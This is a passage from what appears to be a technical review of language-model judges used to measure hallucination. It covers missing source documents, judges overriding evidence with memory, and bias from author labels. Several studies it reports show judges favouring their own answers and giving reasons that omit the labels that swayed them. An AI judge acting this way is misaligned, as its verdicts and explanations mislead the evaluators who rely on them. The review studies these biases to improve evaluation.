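The two newer documents report results separately for difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. On these, GPT-5.6 Luna's factual error rates were more than 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's, but they were only about 30% lower on the other two sets of prompts. A single average would have hidden this difference. Grouping prompts by stakes still doesn't weight errors by severity, so a wrong publication year in a medical answer counts as much as a wrong dose.

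OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It measures how often the new model makes any error, and separately how often it repeats the flagged one. The second measure covers only errors that someone noticed and thought worth reporting. That should exclude many trivial errors, but it also excludes errors that no user recognised, some of which may be the most harmful.

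A more direct method is to have the judge grade the severity of each error, and to report a separate error rate for each severity level. Combining the levels into one score would require deciding how many wrong dates are as bad as one wrong dose, which depends on who will use the model.

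## What happens when the judge cannot see the source document

RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked the hallucinations, includes a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The model was given three retrieved passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. Kumar and colleagues gave this reply to a judge three times without the passages, and each time the judge found nothing wrong. With the passages, the same judge flagged the reply, because the first passage gives a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $500.

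The reply looks like good behaviour because a model should decline to give a figure when its sources contain none. A judge cannot tell from the wording that these sources did contain one.

### Why a cleverer judge does not help

Imagine two versions of this case. In one, the passages never mention cost, and in the other they give a price range. The model writes the same reply both times, so the reply is faithful in the first version and hallucinated in the second. A judge that reads only the reply has the same input in both, so it flags the reply with the same probability, $g$. Over many such pairs it flags a share $g$ of the hallucinated replies and leaves alone a share $1-g$ of the faithful ones. Its balanced accuracy is

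$$\frac{g+(1-g)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}.$$

A more capable judge may have a different $g$, but its balanced accuracy is still at chance.

The general form of this result is the *data-processing inequality* from information theory. Let $A$ be whether the answer is acceptable, $Y$ the answer and $V$ a verdict that depends only on $Y$. Then

$$I(A;V)\le I(A;Y),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the answer carries no information about whether it is acceptable, no amount of work on the answer will produce any.

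Real judges can do better than this for two reasons. Hallucinated answers sometimes look different from sound ones, for example because they contradict themselves. A language model can also use its own knowledge. If that knowledge includes where Marie Curie died, the judge can reject "She died in Paris" without a document. But a rough knowledge of what building work costs is not enough to determine whether three particular passages mentioned a price.

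Relying on its own knowledge also changes what the judge measures, because it will tend to pass true details that the source lacks and flag faithful summaries of surprising articles. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that a judge without the evidence it needs falls back on its prior beliefs and may penalise valid work because it is unfamiliar. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), which tests six models on 1,738 claims, treats the condition without evidence as a measure of what each model already knows.

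### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested how much the missing source matters in practice. They ran each judge twice on the same items, once with the source text in the prompt and once without it, and kept the rest of the prompt identical. Their main judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They repeated some of the tests with two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8.

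The cleanest comparison uses 100 claims from each of the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact, all of which people had checked against a document. The three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Opus costs at least ten times as much per word as Gemini, but scored only 0.012 higher without the document. Giving Gemini the document raised its score by 0.22 overall and improved it on all eleven datasets.

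Most of Gemini's improvement came from false positives. Without the document it flagged 43% of the supported claims, and with it 15%. The share of unsupported claims it caught follows from the balanced accuracy:

$$2(0.575)-0.57=0.58 \qquad\qquad 2(0.795)-0.85=0.74$$

So it caught about 58% of them without the document and 74% with it.

These error rates would badly distort a hallucination rate. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are unsupported. Without the document, the judge flags 58% of those and 43% of the rest, so the measured rate is

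$$0.05(0.58)+0.95(0.43)\approx 44\%.$$

With the document, the same calculation gives 18%.

| True rate | Measured without the document | Measured with the document |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 18% |
| 20% | 46% | 27% |
| 40% | 49% | 39% |

Both judges overstate low hallucination rates, but the one that cannot see the source also makes differences between models look smaller. Under that judge, a model that hallucinates eight times as often as another would look only five percentage points worse. The Rogan–Gladen correction would not make the comparison reliable, because here it turns a one-point error in the measured rate into an error of nearly seven points in the corrected rate.

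The individual flags are not much use either. At a true hallucination rate of 5%, about one in 15 flagged claims would be a real hallucination if the judge had no document, and about one in five if it had one.

Seeing the source does not always help the judge. On HaluEval's summaries of long documents, it raised Gemini's balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and on its dialogues from 0.614 to 0.639. Both changes could be noise. In translations from English, seeing the English sentence lowered the share of errors the judge found by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the English text made the judge focus on whether the translation kept the meaning and pay less attention to other kinds of mistake.

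### Missed errors and false alarms

On RAGTruth, seeing the source at first seems to help the judge find many more errors. In 400 answers with 562 marked errors, Gemini found 366 (65%) without the passages and 514 (91%) with them.

However, these counts rely on a small language model to decide whether each of the judge's free-text complaints referred to a marked error. Kumar and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which requires the judge's quotation to overlap the marked phrase. Under that rule, the judge found 95% of errors without the passages and 92% with them, so the gain disappears.

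The second rule also has a weakness, because a judge that quotes nearly everything will hit nearly every marked phrase, whether or not it has identified the errors. In answers with no errors, evidence-blind judges marked 73–80% of the text as wrong. Judges with the passages also flagged too much, marking 25–57%.

RAGTruth's own scoring method avoids the matching problem by comparing the characters the judge flagged with the characters people marked, so it penalises judges that flag too much. On a subset of 300 answers, the three judges had F1 scores of 0.185 to 0.217 (Opus) without the passages and 0.336 (Gemini) to 0.476 with them.

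Kumar and colleagues also tried to improve the evidence-blind judge by having it look for contradictions within the answer, though an answer can misreport its source without contradicting itself. The change cut the judge's false positives by about two thirds, but the share of errors it found fell from 65% to 30%.

On FRANK, a set of news summaries with a label for each sentence, the article instead helped only by reducing the number of correct sentences the judge flagged. Without the article, the judge found 93% of the false sentences, but only because it flagged most sentences, including 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it found 84% of the false sentences and flagged 31% of the correct ones.

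### A reference summary, the wrong document and the question

Evaluators who lack the source often have another text they can show the judge. FRANK includes a human-written reference summary of each article, so Kumar and colleagues tried giving the judge that summary, the article or both.

| Shown with the summary | False sentences found | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
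| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The judge did no better with the reference summary than with nothing, and adding the reference to the article removed most of the article's benefit. Two good summaries of one article can select different facts, so a judge comparing a new summary with the reference will find no support for facts the reference leaves out. Surprisingly, the judge still made this comparison when it also had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they did not test this explanation. The problem does not extend to questions with a single right answer, where the judge did better with a reference answer than with the supporting passage.

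A judge given the wrong document can do worse than a judge given none. On RAGTruth, the team replaced each item's passages with another item's passages of the same type and length. The next table uses the more generous way of matching the judge's complaints to errors.

| Shown with the answer | Marked errors found | False positives per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 12.4 |
| The wrong passages | 76% | 20.9 |
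| The right passages | 92% | 7.5 |

The judge caught more of the marked errors with the wrong passages than with none, but probably only because it flagged more text overall and so matched more marked phrases by chance. If a judge fetches its own evidence, as HalluHard's does, and the search returns an irrelevant page, it may reject correct claims that it would otherwise have accepted.

Showing the judge the user's question can make it less accurate. On HaluEval's question-answering data, a judge given only the answer wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers. When it was also given the question, it wrongly flagged 54%, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.790 to 0.645. Kumar and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They attribute the result to the judge generating its own answer to the question and marking down anything different. The wording of the two prompts also differed, so the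 question may not be the whole cause. On RAGTruth, adding the question made little difference.

### How much of the source the judge needs

Long sources take a lot of compute to process, and detectors do worse on them, so it would help if a judge could work from an extract. The team tested this on 166 RAGTruth answers, 33 of which had no errors. For each claim in an answer, they selected the three source sentences most similar to it. Together, the selected sentences made up 11% of the source text.

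| What the judge sees | Marked errors found | False positives per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Only the closest sentences | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Everything except those sentences | 87.0% | nearly three times as many as with the whole source |
| The whole source, with a citation required for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |

With the extract, the judge kept nearly all of its ability to find errors but produced slightly more false positives. When the evidence lacked the relevant sentences (third row), the judge still found most of the errors, because unsupported claims still had no support, but it could no longer tell that the sound claims were supported.

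Requiring a citation for each complaint seems a simple way to reduce false positives, though the improvement amounts to about 16 fewer complaints across 33 error-free answers. Hiding the right passages among ten unrelated documents did modest harm, lowering the share of errors the judge found from 92% to 87%.

However, giving the judge an extract does not solve the problem of long documents. On HaluEval's summaries, showing the judge only the most relevant parts of the source changed its balanced accuracy from 0.692 to 0.680. Having it restate the source before judging lowered its accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were accurate.

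### An entailment model as the judge

Kumar and colleagues also built a judge without a text-generating model. A small entailment model compares the claims in an answer with the sentences of the source and with what the question requires. A program then links them in a graph by relations such as support and conflict, and identifies errors by looking for patterns in the graph.

On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph found 92.7% of the marked errors, while Gemini found 91.5% with the same passages. The graph also raised fewer false positives, 5.6 per error-free answer compared with 7.5 for Gemini. Without the graph, the same entailment model comparing pairs of texts found only 64% of the errors.

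The graph failed on summaries, where models rephrase the source. On HaluEval's summaries, it flagged 96% of the hallucinated ones and 92% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 0.621, below the 0.75 published for MiniCheck. It therefore handles paraphrase poorly, as entailment models usually do. It also depends on the source more than a language model does, because it has no other knowledge to use. Without a source, it labels every claim unsupported.

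### Revising answers on the judge's advice

Some systems send a judge's error reports back to the model so that it can correct its answer. In one test, the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered 300 HaluEval questions and got 77% right. It then revised its answers once, using Gemini's reports. Accuracy fell to 73% when Gemini had not seen the supporting passages. It rose to 78% when Gemini had seen them, a change within noise.

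Telling Llama to revise without giving it a report lowered the figure to 74%, so most of the damage may have come from reconsidering answers that were already right. The contrast was much larger with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Accuracy fell by 7 points when Haiku lacked the passages and rose by 16 when it had them.

### Weaknesses of the study

Before running their experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down predictions with numerical thresholds. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. Many of the failed predictions used information theory to predict which individual items would benefit most from the source. The predictions about the gap on LLM-AggreFact between judges with and without the document succeeded.

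Outsiders cannot check that the predictions came before the results, because the team stored them in a private repository with no independent timestamp. The team says the main RAGTruth comparison and an early FRANK run were already complete when it recorded its first prediction. Nobody read the matched complaints by hand. The LLM-AggreFact result is the most trustworthy because it compares the judge's verdicts directly with human labels, without any matching.

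*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different experimental design. Its system accepts a judge's verdict only if it can keep the share of wrong verdicts under a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, a small judge could rule on 74% of HotpotQA questions when it could retrieve evidence, but on at most 7% without new evidence. Asking it to reconsider its own verdict barely helped.

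### Judges that have the evidence and ignore it

Even when given the source, a judge may rely on what it learned in training, as GPT-4o sometimes did on FHSumBench. The judge's accuracy will look high as long as what it learned is correct.

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* by removing the evidence, a method they call Fact-Ablated Evaluation. A model receives a claim and a set of sentences, decides whether the sentences support or refute the claim, and cites the ones it used. The program deletes the cited sentences and repeats the question, four times in all. Once the evidence is gone, the model should answer that it doesn't have enough information.

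The table gives results for FEVER, a large set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The last two columns show how often the model still gave the original correct label, so a model that relied only on the evidence would score close to zero there.

| Model | Correct with all the evidence | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 39% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 20% | 1% |
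| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | 27% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with evidence removed | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The figures support a weaker claim than Deng and colleagues' conclusion that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence. After one deletion, other sentences may still support the claim, so a model that repeats its verdict could be judging the remaining text correctly. By the fourth deletion, Gemini and Qwen had almost entirely stopped giving the original label, but GPT-4o mini and Llama had not, which is better evidence that they relied on memory. On SciFact, where the claims come from scientific research, all four models had lost at least 93% of their original accuracy by then, perhaps because they had memorized fewer of the facts.

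The fine-tuned Llama is the most worrying case. Its training examples always included the evidence, so fine-tuning never taught it to say when evidence was missing. It had the highest accuracy in the table, so an ordinary accuracy test would have ranked it first, but it was almost as accurate after the sentences it cited were removed. Its answers must have come largely from memory or from clues in the wording of the claims.

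The last row shows that training can fix the problem. Deng and colleagues gave Llama each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without, and trained it to withhold judgement when the evidence was missing. This barely lowered accuracy on FEVER. On climate claims, though, accuracy was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that the ordinarily fine-tuned model got some claims right by using knowledge outside the supplied text.

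### When the evidence contradicts the judge

A judge's memory harms its grading most when it contradicts the text. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against the reference they received. Each judge saw two answers and should have accepted the one that matched the new reference and rejected the one that matched the old reference.

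The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the new reference was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected both answers would score 50%, and one that ignored the reference and relied on correct memory would score close to zero. Llama scored 36.2%, so it must have accepted at least 28% of the answers that contradicted its reference. Across the judges, the most common failure was rejecting an answer that clearly matched the reference.

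Confusion over the strange references does not seem to explain the judges' errors. When Lee and colleagues used a wrong reference that the judge itself believed, accuracy hardly changed. More detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

Nobody would choose false references for a real benchmark, but the same conflict arises when the facts have changed since the judge was trained. The judge could then mistake a summary's correct naming of a country's new president for a hallucination.

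Lee and colleagues' claim that all the judges lose substantial accuracy seems too strong for GPT-5, whose largest drop on any of the four datasets, with either random or plausible swaps, was 2.8 points. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge where it disagreed with human graders, but suggests that stronger models could make the problem worse, because GPT-5.2 had the steepest fall in performance when a supplied text contradicted what the model knew and the task called for that knowledge. That seems to show the model relying on the text over its own knowledge, which is the opposite of a judge ignoring its reference, so Lee and colleagues' GPT-5 results are more relevant here.

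Even a judge that mostly follows the text can have smaller biases. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to turn short database entries about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some entries were true, and in others the team had swapped names, places or dates. The model Kimi K3 saw each entry and rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully the sentence expressed it.

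In Kimi's ratings of the whole set, models were only 0.05 points less faithful to altered entries than to true ones. People rated 648 of the same sentences, and Kimi's ratings were higher than theirs by 0.35 points when the entry was true and by 0.16 when it was altered. The difference of 0.19 points is about four times the effect the experiment was meant to measure, so that effect could come entirely from the judge.

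With another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the gap was 0.18 for the same sentences. Someone using only DeepSeek might have concluded that models resist writing things they believe to be false. Kimi's figure is more credible, because DeepSeek agreed with people much less than Kimi did on a sample set aside for checking. The bias would be hard to detect from overall agreement, because it shows up only when an evaluator compares the judge with people separately on true and altered entries.

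### Leaving out the evidence on purpose

When there is no source to show, or finding one takes too long, an evidence-blind judge can still help estimate whether a claim is true of the world, because it can draw on its own knowledge.

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, compared 18 ways of checking a claim without retrieving a source. They used three small open models and nine datasets of single claims. The simplest method is to ask the model how likely the claim is to be true. Others use the model's internal activations or the probabilities it gives to the words of the claim.

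The team's own method, INTRA, trains a probe on each layer in the middle third of the model and combines the probes' estimates. For comparison, the researchers gave the models five short extracts from a web search.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Small models, asked directly | 0.720 |
| Small models, INTRA | 0.733 |
| Small models, asked directly with search extracts | 0.775 |
| GPT-4.1, without search | 0.840 |

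INTRA came fairly close to the small models with search and took about a twentieth of the computing time. GPT-4.1, which looked nothing up, did better than both. The reverse happened on LLM-AggreFact, where an expensive judge without the document did far worse than a cheap one with it. Much of the difference comes from what the judge is checking. A larger model has learned more about the world, so it is better at recognising false claims about cities or companies, but it cannot learn in advance what a particular document says. Five search extracts are also weaker evidence than the full document a claim is supposed to rest on.

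The method is least reliable in the cases where a check is most useful. Some of the simpler probability measures failed on the most obscure subjects. When the models were asked directly about claims in languages other than English, they refused to answer or gave similar non-answers in up to 58% of cases.

*From Tokens to Semantics*, by researchers at the bank BNY, looks for hallucinations without a trusted reference. It measures semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies) across ten answers to the same question, the model's uncertainty about its words, or both. Neither measure requires judging the facts, so the method can work on subjects where no judge has reliable knowledge.

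No single method was best on all seven of BNY's datasets. Standard semantic entropy could not detect a hallucination when the model made the same mistake every time. This was true of 39% of the questions that produced hallucinations in a dataset of ambiguous questions, and of 99% in a dataset of financial text summaries. Measuring uncertainty about individual words caught some of these repeated mistakes. But between 21% and 56% of them, depending on the dataset, had lower word-level uncertainty than a typical sound answer, so a detector using that measure would rate them as more reliable.

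## What happens when the judge does not know who wrote the claim

A judge that knows who wrote a claim can let the author's reputation fill gaps in the evidence. Suppose a judge believes that model A gets 5% of its claims wrong and model B gets 30% wrong. Both make the same claim, and the judge finds evidence that is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is false as if it is true. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the claim is false are

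$$3\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 0.16 \text{ for A} \qquad\qquad 3\times\frac{0.30}{0.70}\approx 1.29 \text{ for B,}$$

or probabilities of 14% and 56%. A judge that flags whatever is more likely false than true would pass A's claim and flag B's, although the words and the evidence are identical.

Considering a model's reputation is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust an answer. In a benchmark it is circular, because the benchmark is supposed to measure how often each model is wrong, and the judge's prior opinion about that affects the result. A model with a bad reputation could keep getting bad scores after it had improved.

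### Separating the name from the text

The usual experiment for testing whether an author's name affects a judge's verdict keeps the text fixed and has the judge rate it with no author named, with the true author and with a false one. The false name shows whether the verdict depends on the name or the text. Comparing verdicts on two authors' own writing can't show this, because the texts differ as well as the names.

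In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged blog posts that the three had written. Claude preferred its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels and 60% of the time with correct ones. When its posts carried Gemini's name, the figure fell to 18.5%.

### Opinions under ten author labels

The source-framing experiment by Germani and Spitale is much larger, with 192,000 ratings. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a Mistral model each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 topics, such as pandemic lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how far it agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions. One condition named no author, and the others named a person, a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

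When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek's ratings fell the most, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, Grok 2's ratings fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by less than 3. Attributing the statements to an unspecified language model changed average ratings by less than a point.

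An example from DeepSeek suggests how this happens. The model rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person", and at 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The second rating seems to partly reflect whether such a person would make the statement, rather than whether DeepSeek agreed with it.

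The experiment does not measure how well judges detect factual errors. Whether governments should recognise Taiwan has no reference answer, so no rating can be a false positive or a missed hallucination. The name of a claim's author probably influences a judge less when the claim is about where Marie Curie died, especially if the judge can check a biography.

### Expert, human, language model or unknown

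*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) came closer to fact-checking. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose the better of two texts and gave a reason. The texts were 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of questions and long explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The prompt attributed each text to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked the models again.

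GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 62 pairs when that answer was labelled "expert" and the other "unknown". With the labels swapped, it chose the first answer in 44. The paper calls this 18-point difference the verdict shift rate and defines it as the share of verdicts that flip. But the difference is a net figure, so at least 18 verdicts changed and perhaps many more, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

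| Net shift towards the first label, in points | Factual answers, GPT-4o | Factual answers, Gemini | Stories, GPT-4o | Stories, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges. On factual answers, swapping the labels "human" and "language model" produced a net shift of 6 or 7 points in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-235B. On stories, the shift ranged from 7 points for Gemini to 45 for Gemma 3 27B.

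So labels matter on factual questions too, but mostly less than on stories. With 100 pairs, a net shift of 4 could easily be chance, though every comparison in the table shifts in the same direction. The instructions were to pick the better answer, considering correctness and clarity, and a label can sway that choice when two answers are about equally good. A judge that has to decide whether a date matches a document faces fewer close calls.

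The judges' reasons were little help in detecting the labels' effect. In the 2025 experiment, they never mentioned the labels. In the 2026 experiment, the human and language-model labels appeared in no more than 2% of any judge's reasons. But Qwen3's reasons on factual answers mentioned labels about the author's education 76% of the time and labels giving the author's ethnicity 46% of the time, though the ethnicity labels moved its verdicts by only 3 points. Swapping the labels is therefore a better test than reading the reasons, which can omit a label that affected the verdict or mention one that made little difference.

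Asking the judge to reason first may make source labels influence it more. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave judges two summaries by the same language model and labelled one as coming from an older kind of system. In five open models, the labels shifted between 29% and 51% of the verdicts' probability, and up to 71% with a step-by-step prompt.

### Why removing the name may not be enough

Leaving the author's name out of the prompt takes no extra work and removes the effects of labels. But a judge may still favour its own writing, a tendency called *self-preference*, because it recognises the style or finds the text familiar.

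Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions that American doctors had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. A judge that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one, so the team compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave the same answer:

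$$D = \bar{r}_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

A positive $D$ means the judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. All eight judges had a positive average, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the overall average was 1.22. The team repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the models' names visible. The average fell slightly, from 1.24 with the names hidden to 1.15 with them visible, so hiding the names had not reduced self-preference.

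$D$ is less useful for comparing judges, because its maximum depends on how the other judges rank a model's answers. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so Opus could only have reached about 1.01 even if it had ranked itself first every time. Its figure of 0.97 is close to that limit, although it looks moderate.

The seven other judges' rankings also don't measure truth. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing them with doctors' rankings, and a judge might rank its own answer highly because it has correct information that the others lack.

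*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from an experiment without any prose. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored one another's choices from 1 to 7. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between choices. With labels, self-preference returned, and scores were 0.43 points higher when the prompt described a set as "your own selection" than when it attributed the set to "another language model", regardless of who had chosen it.

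The two results are compatible if blind self-preference comes mainly from style or from beliefs about the right answer. The medical answers contained both, but the story choices were not in the judge's wording and could not be false. For hallucination rates, shared beliefs are the bigger concern because hiding the author does not remove them.

### When a judge approves its own mistakes

A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may be biased toward its own work, or the question may be too hard for it to judge well. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by replacing the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge supports both about equally, its error comes from difficulty judging the question rather than self-preference.

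The table shows the TruthfulQA results. The first two columns give the average probability that the judge voted for the worse answer. The second column is calculated from the other two.

| Judge | Its own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.4% | 26.7% | 11.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 28.5% | 9.1 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.9% | 16.6% | 12.3 points |

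Across all their tests, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the apparent self-preference to uncertainty. On news summaries, GPT-4 even supported other models' inferior work more than its own. But all three judges still showed some self-preference on TruthfulQA. A panel of other language models decided which TruthfulQA answers were worse, so these figures also depend on the panel's judgement.

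The first column matters as well as the last when measuring hallucination. If Llama judges itself, all of its mistakes make the benchmark less accurate, whatever their cause.

Stronger judges can still be biased towards their own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were right. On some tests, though, they stuck to their own answers more often when those answers were wrong. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, judges favoured their own answers more when those answers were incorrect.

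In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), however, a model approved answers in much the same pattern whether it judged its own answer immediately after writing it or acted as an outside judge. Reading the reasoning behind an answer misled it in both roles, so knowing that the answer was its own seems to have had little further effect.

When judges rate faithfulness to a document, their measured bias toward their own models is fairly small. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that judges rated their own models' responses 3.23% higher on average. They therefore average the scores of three judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If each judge adds three points to its own model, the average still adds one point to each of those three models and nothing to a fourth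 company's. Tamber and colleagues use only one judge in FaithJudge to save money. They also found that a majority vote of three judges was sometimes less accurate than a single judge.

Using a judge from a company with no model in the test avoids direct self-preference. Choosing a different model from the same company may not be enough, because related models can share style and mistakes.

### Changing the style

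Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to keep judges from recognizing their own answers. Each judge read a long passage, a multiple-choice question and two answers with reasons, one of them its own, and was asked to pick the correct answer. The researchers took the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, and had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

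With this small change, Mistral Small picked the right answer in 33.5% of these cases, up from 26.8%, and three other judges improved by about 3 points each. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and altered answers. But the four judges became only 1 to 3 points worse at identifying their own answers, so this may not explain the whole improvement.

Disguising authorship more thoroughly increased self-preference in a test by Mahbub and Feng, who had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once the stylistic differences were gone. Rewording can hide a model's habits of phrasing, but it does not make a false claim less convincing to a judge that shares the error.

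### An author-blind protocol

Suppose four models have each written biographies of Marie Curie and other scientists, and an evaluator wants to know what share of each model's claims is false. The evaluator could measure this as follows, without telling the judge which model wrote each claim.

1. One program extracts the claims from all four models' biographies and gives each claim a random number. A separate file, which the judge never sees, records who wrote which.
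2. A model that is neither the judge nor under test rewrites each claim as one plain sentence. "Tragically, Curie passed away in Paris, France (1934)!" becomes "Marie Curie died in Paris in 1934." Names, numbers and qualifiers such as "probably" have to survive, and so does the error. A rewriter that knows Curie died in the Alps might quietly correct it.
3. A program checks that every name and number is still there, and an entailment model checks that each version implies the other. A person compares a sample by hand.
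4. The evaluator merges claims that say the same thing, then pools and shuffles the rest. If three models wrote that Curie was born in Warsaw, the judge rules on it once and all three get the same verdict. The judge sees one claim at a time, so it can't compare authors.
5. Each claim goes to the judge with its evidence, because a judge without the source document is usually much less accurate. To measure factual correctness, the evaluator should find the evidence independently. A model's own citations can give it away, as with Opus's preference for encyclopedias in HalluHard.

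When the judge has finished, the evaluator uses the file to return each verdict to the right model.

The experiments on labels and self-preference support individual steps, but none of them tests the whole sequence on hallucination rates.

### Testing for leaked authorship

To check whether rewording the claims hid their source, the evaluator can show the reworded claims to the judge in a separate session, list the four models and ask which one wrote each claim. A judge who guesses will be right about 25% of the time. With 400 claims, 100 from each model, a score between about 21% and 29% is compatible with guessing, while 40% would mean that the judge can still identify the source of some claims. Repeating the test with the original wording shows how much the rewording helped.

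A judge that fails this test may still respond to traces of the source that it can't name, so it is worth training a classifier on the same task. The classifier should be tested on scientists it wasn't trained on, or it may learn which source wrote about which scientist. Complete anonymity is probably unattainable. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, all the models chose from the same fixed sentences, yet a simple classifier identified the right one of ten models 50.7% of the time from those choices alone.

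But those same judges showed no self-preference without labels, so a leak does not necessarily bias verdicts. To test whether it does, the evaluator can add outside judges and compare how often each judge flags the same claims.

| Claims flagged | By the judge's own model | By the other models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge under test | 6% | 12% | 6 points |
| Outside judges | 9% | 12% | 3 points |

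In this invented example, every judge finds fewer errors in the output of one judge's own model, but that judge measures a gap of 6 points where the others measure 3. The extra 3 points could come from self-preference or from better knowledge. To find out which, people would need to check the claims on which the judges disagree.

A simple way to test the effect of names is to ask the same question with and without a named source and see whether the result changes. This advice accompanied Germani and Spitale's experiment and was distributed by the science news service idw. An evaluator can run the test on a few hundred claims, using both true and false names.

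### What blinding costs

Extraction can strip a claim of its context, and rewording adds errors. Suppose 2% of one model's claims are false and 4% of another's, and the rewriter makes 1% of the true claims false. Even a perfect judge would then report error rates of about 3% and 5%, so the second model's rate would appear to be about 1.7 times the first's instead of twice.

When Mahbub and Feng restyled computer programs without meaning to change how the programs behaved, about 2% gave different output. Running the programs revealed these failures, but there is no equally reliable way to check whether restyled prose has kept its meaning.

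Hedges also make it harder to hide the source. If a model writes "probably" more often than other models, keeping the word may help the judge identify it. Deleting the word makes the claim more confident than the original, so the judge could count a cautious guess as a hallucination.

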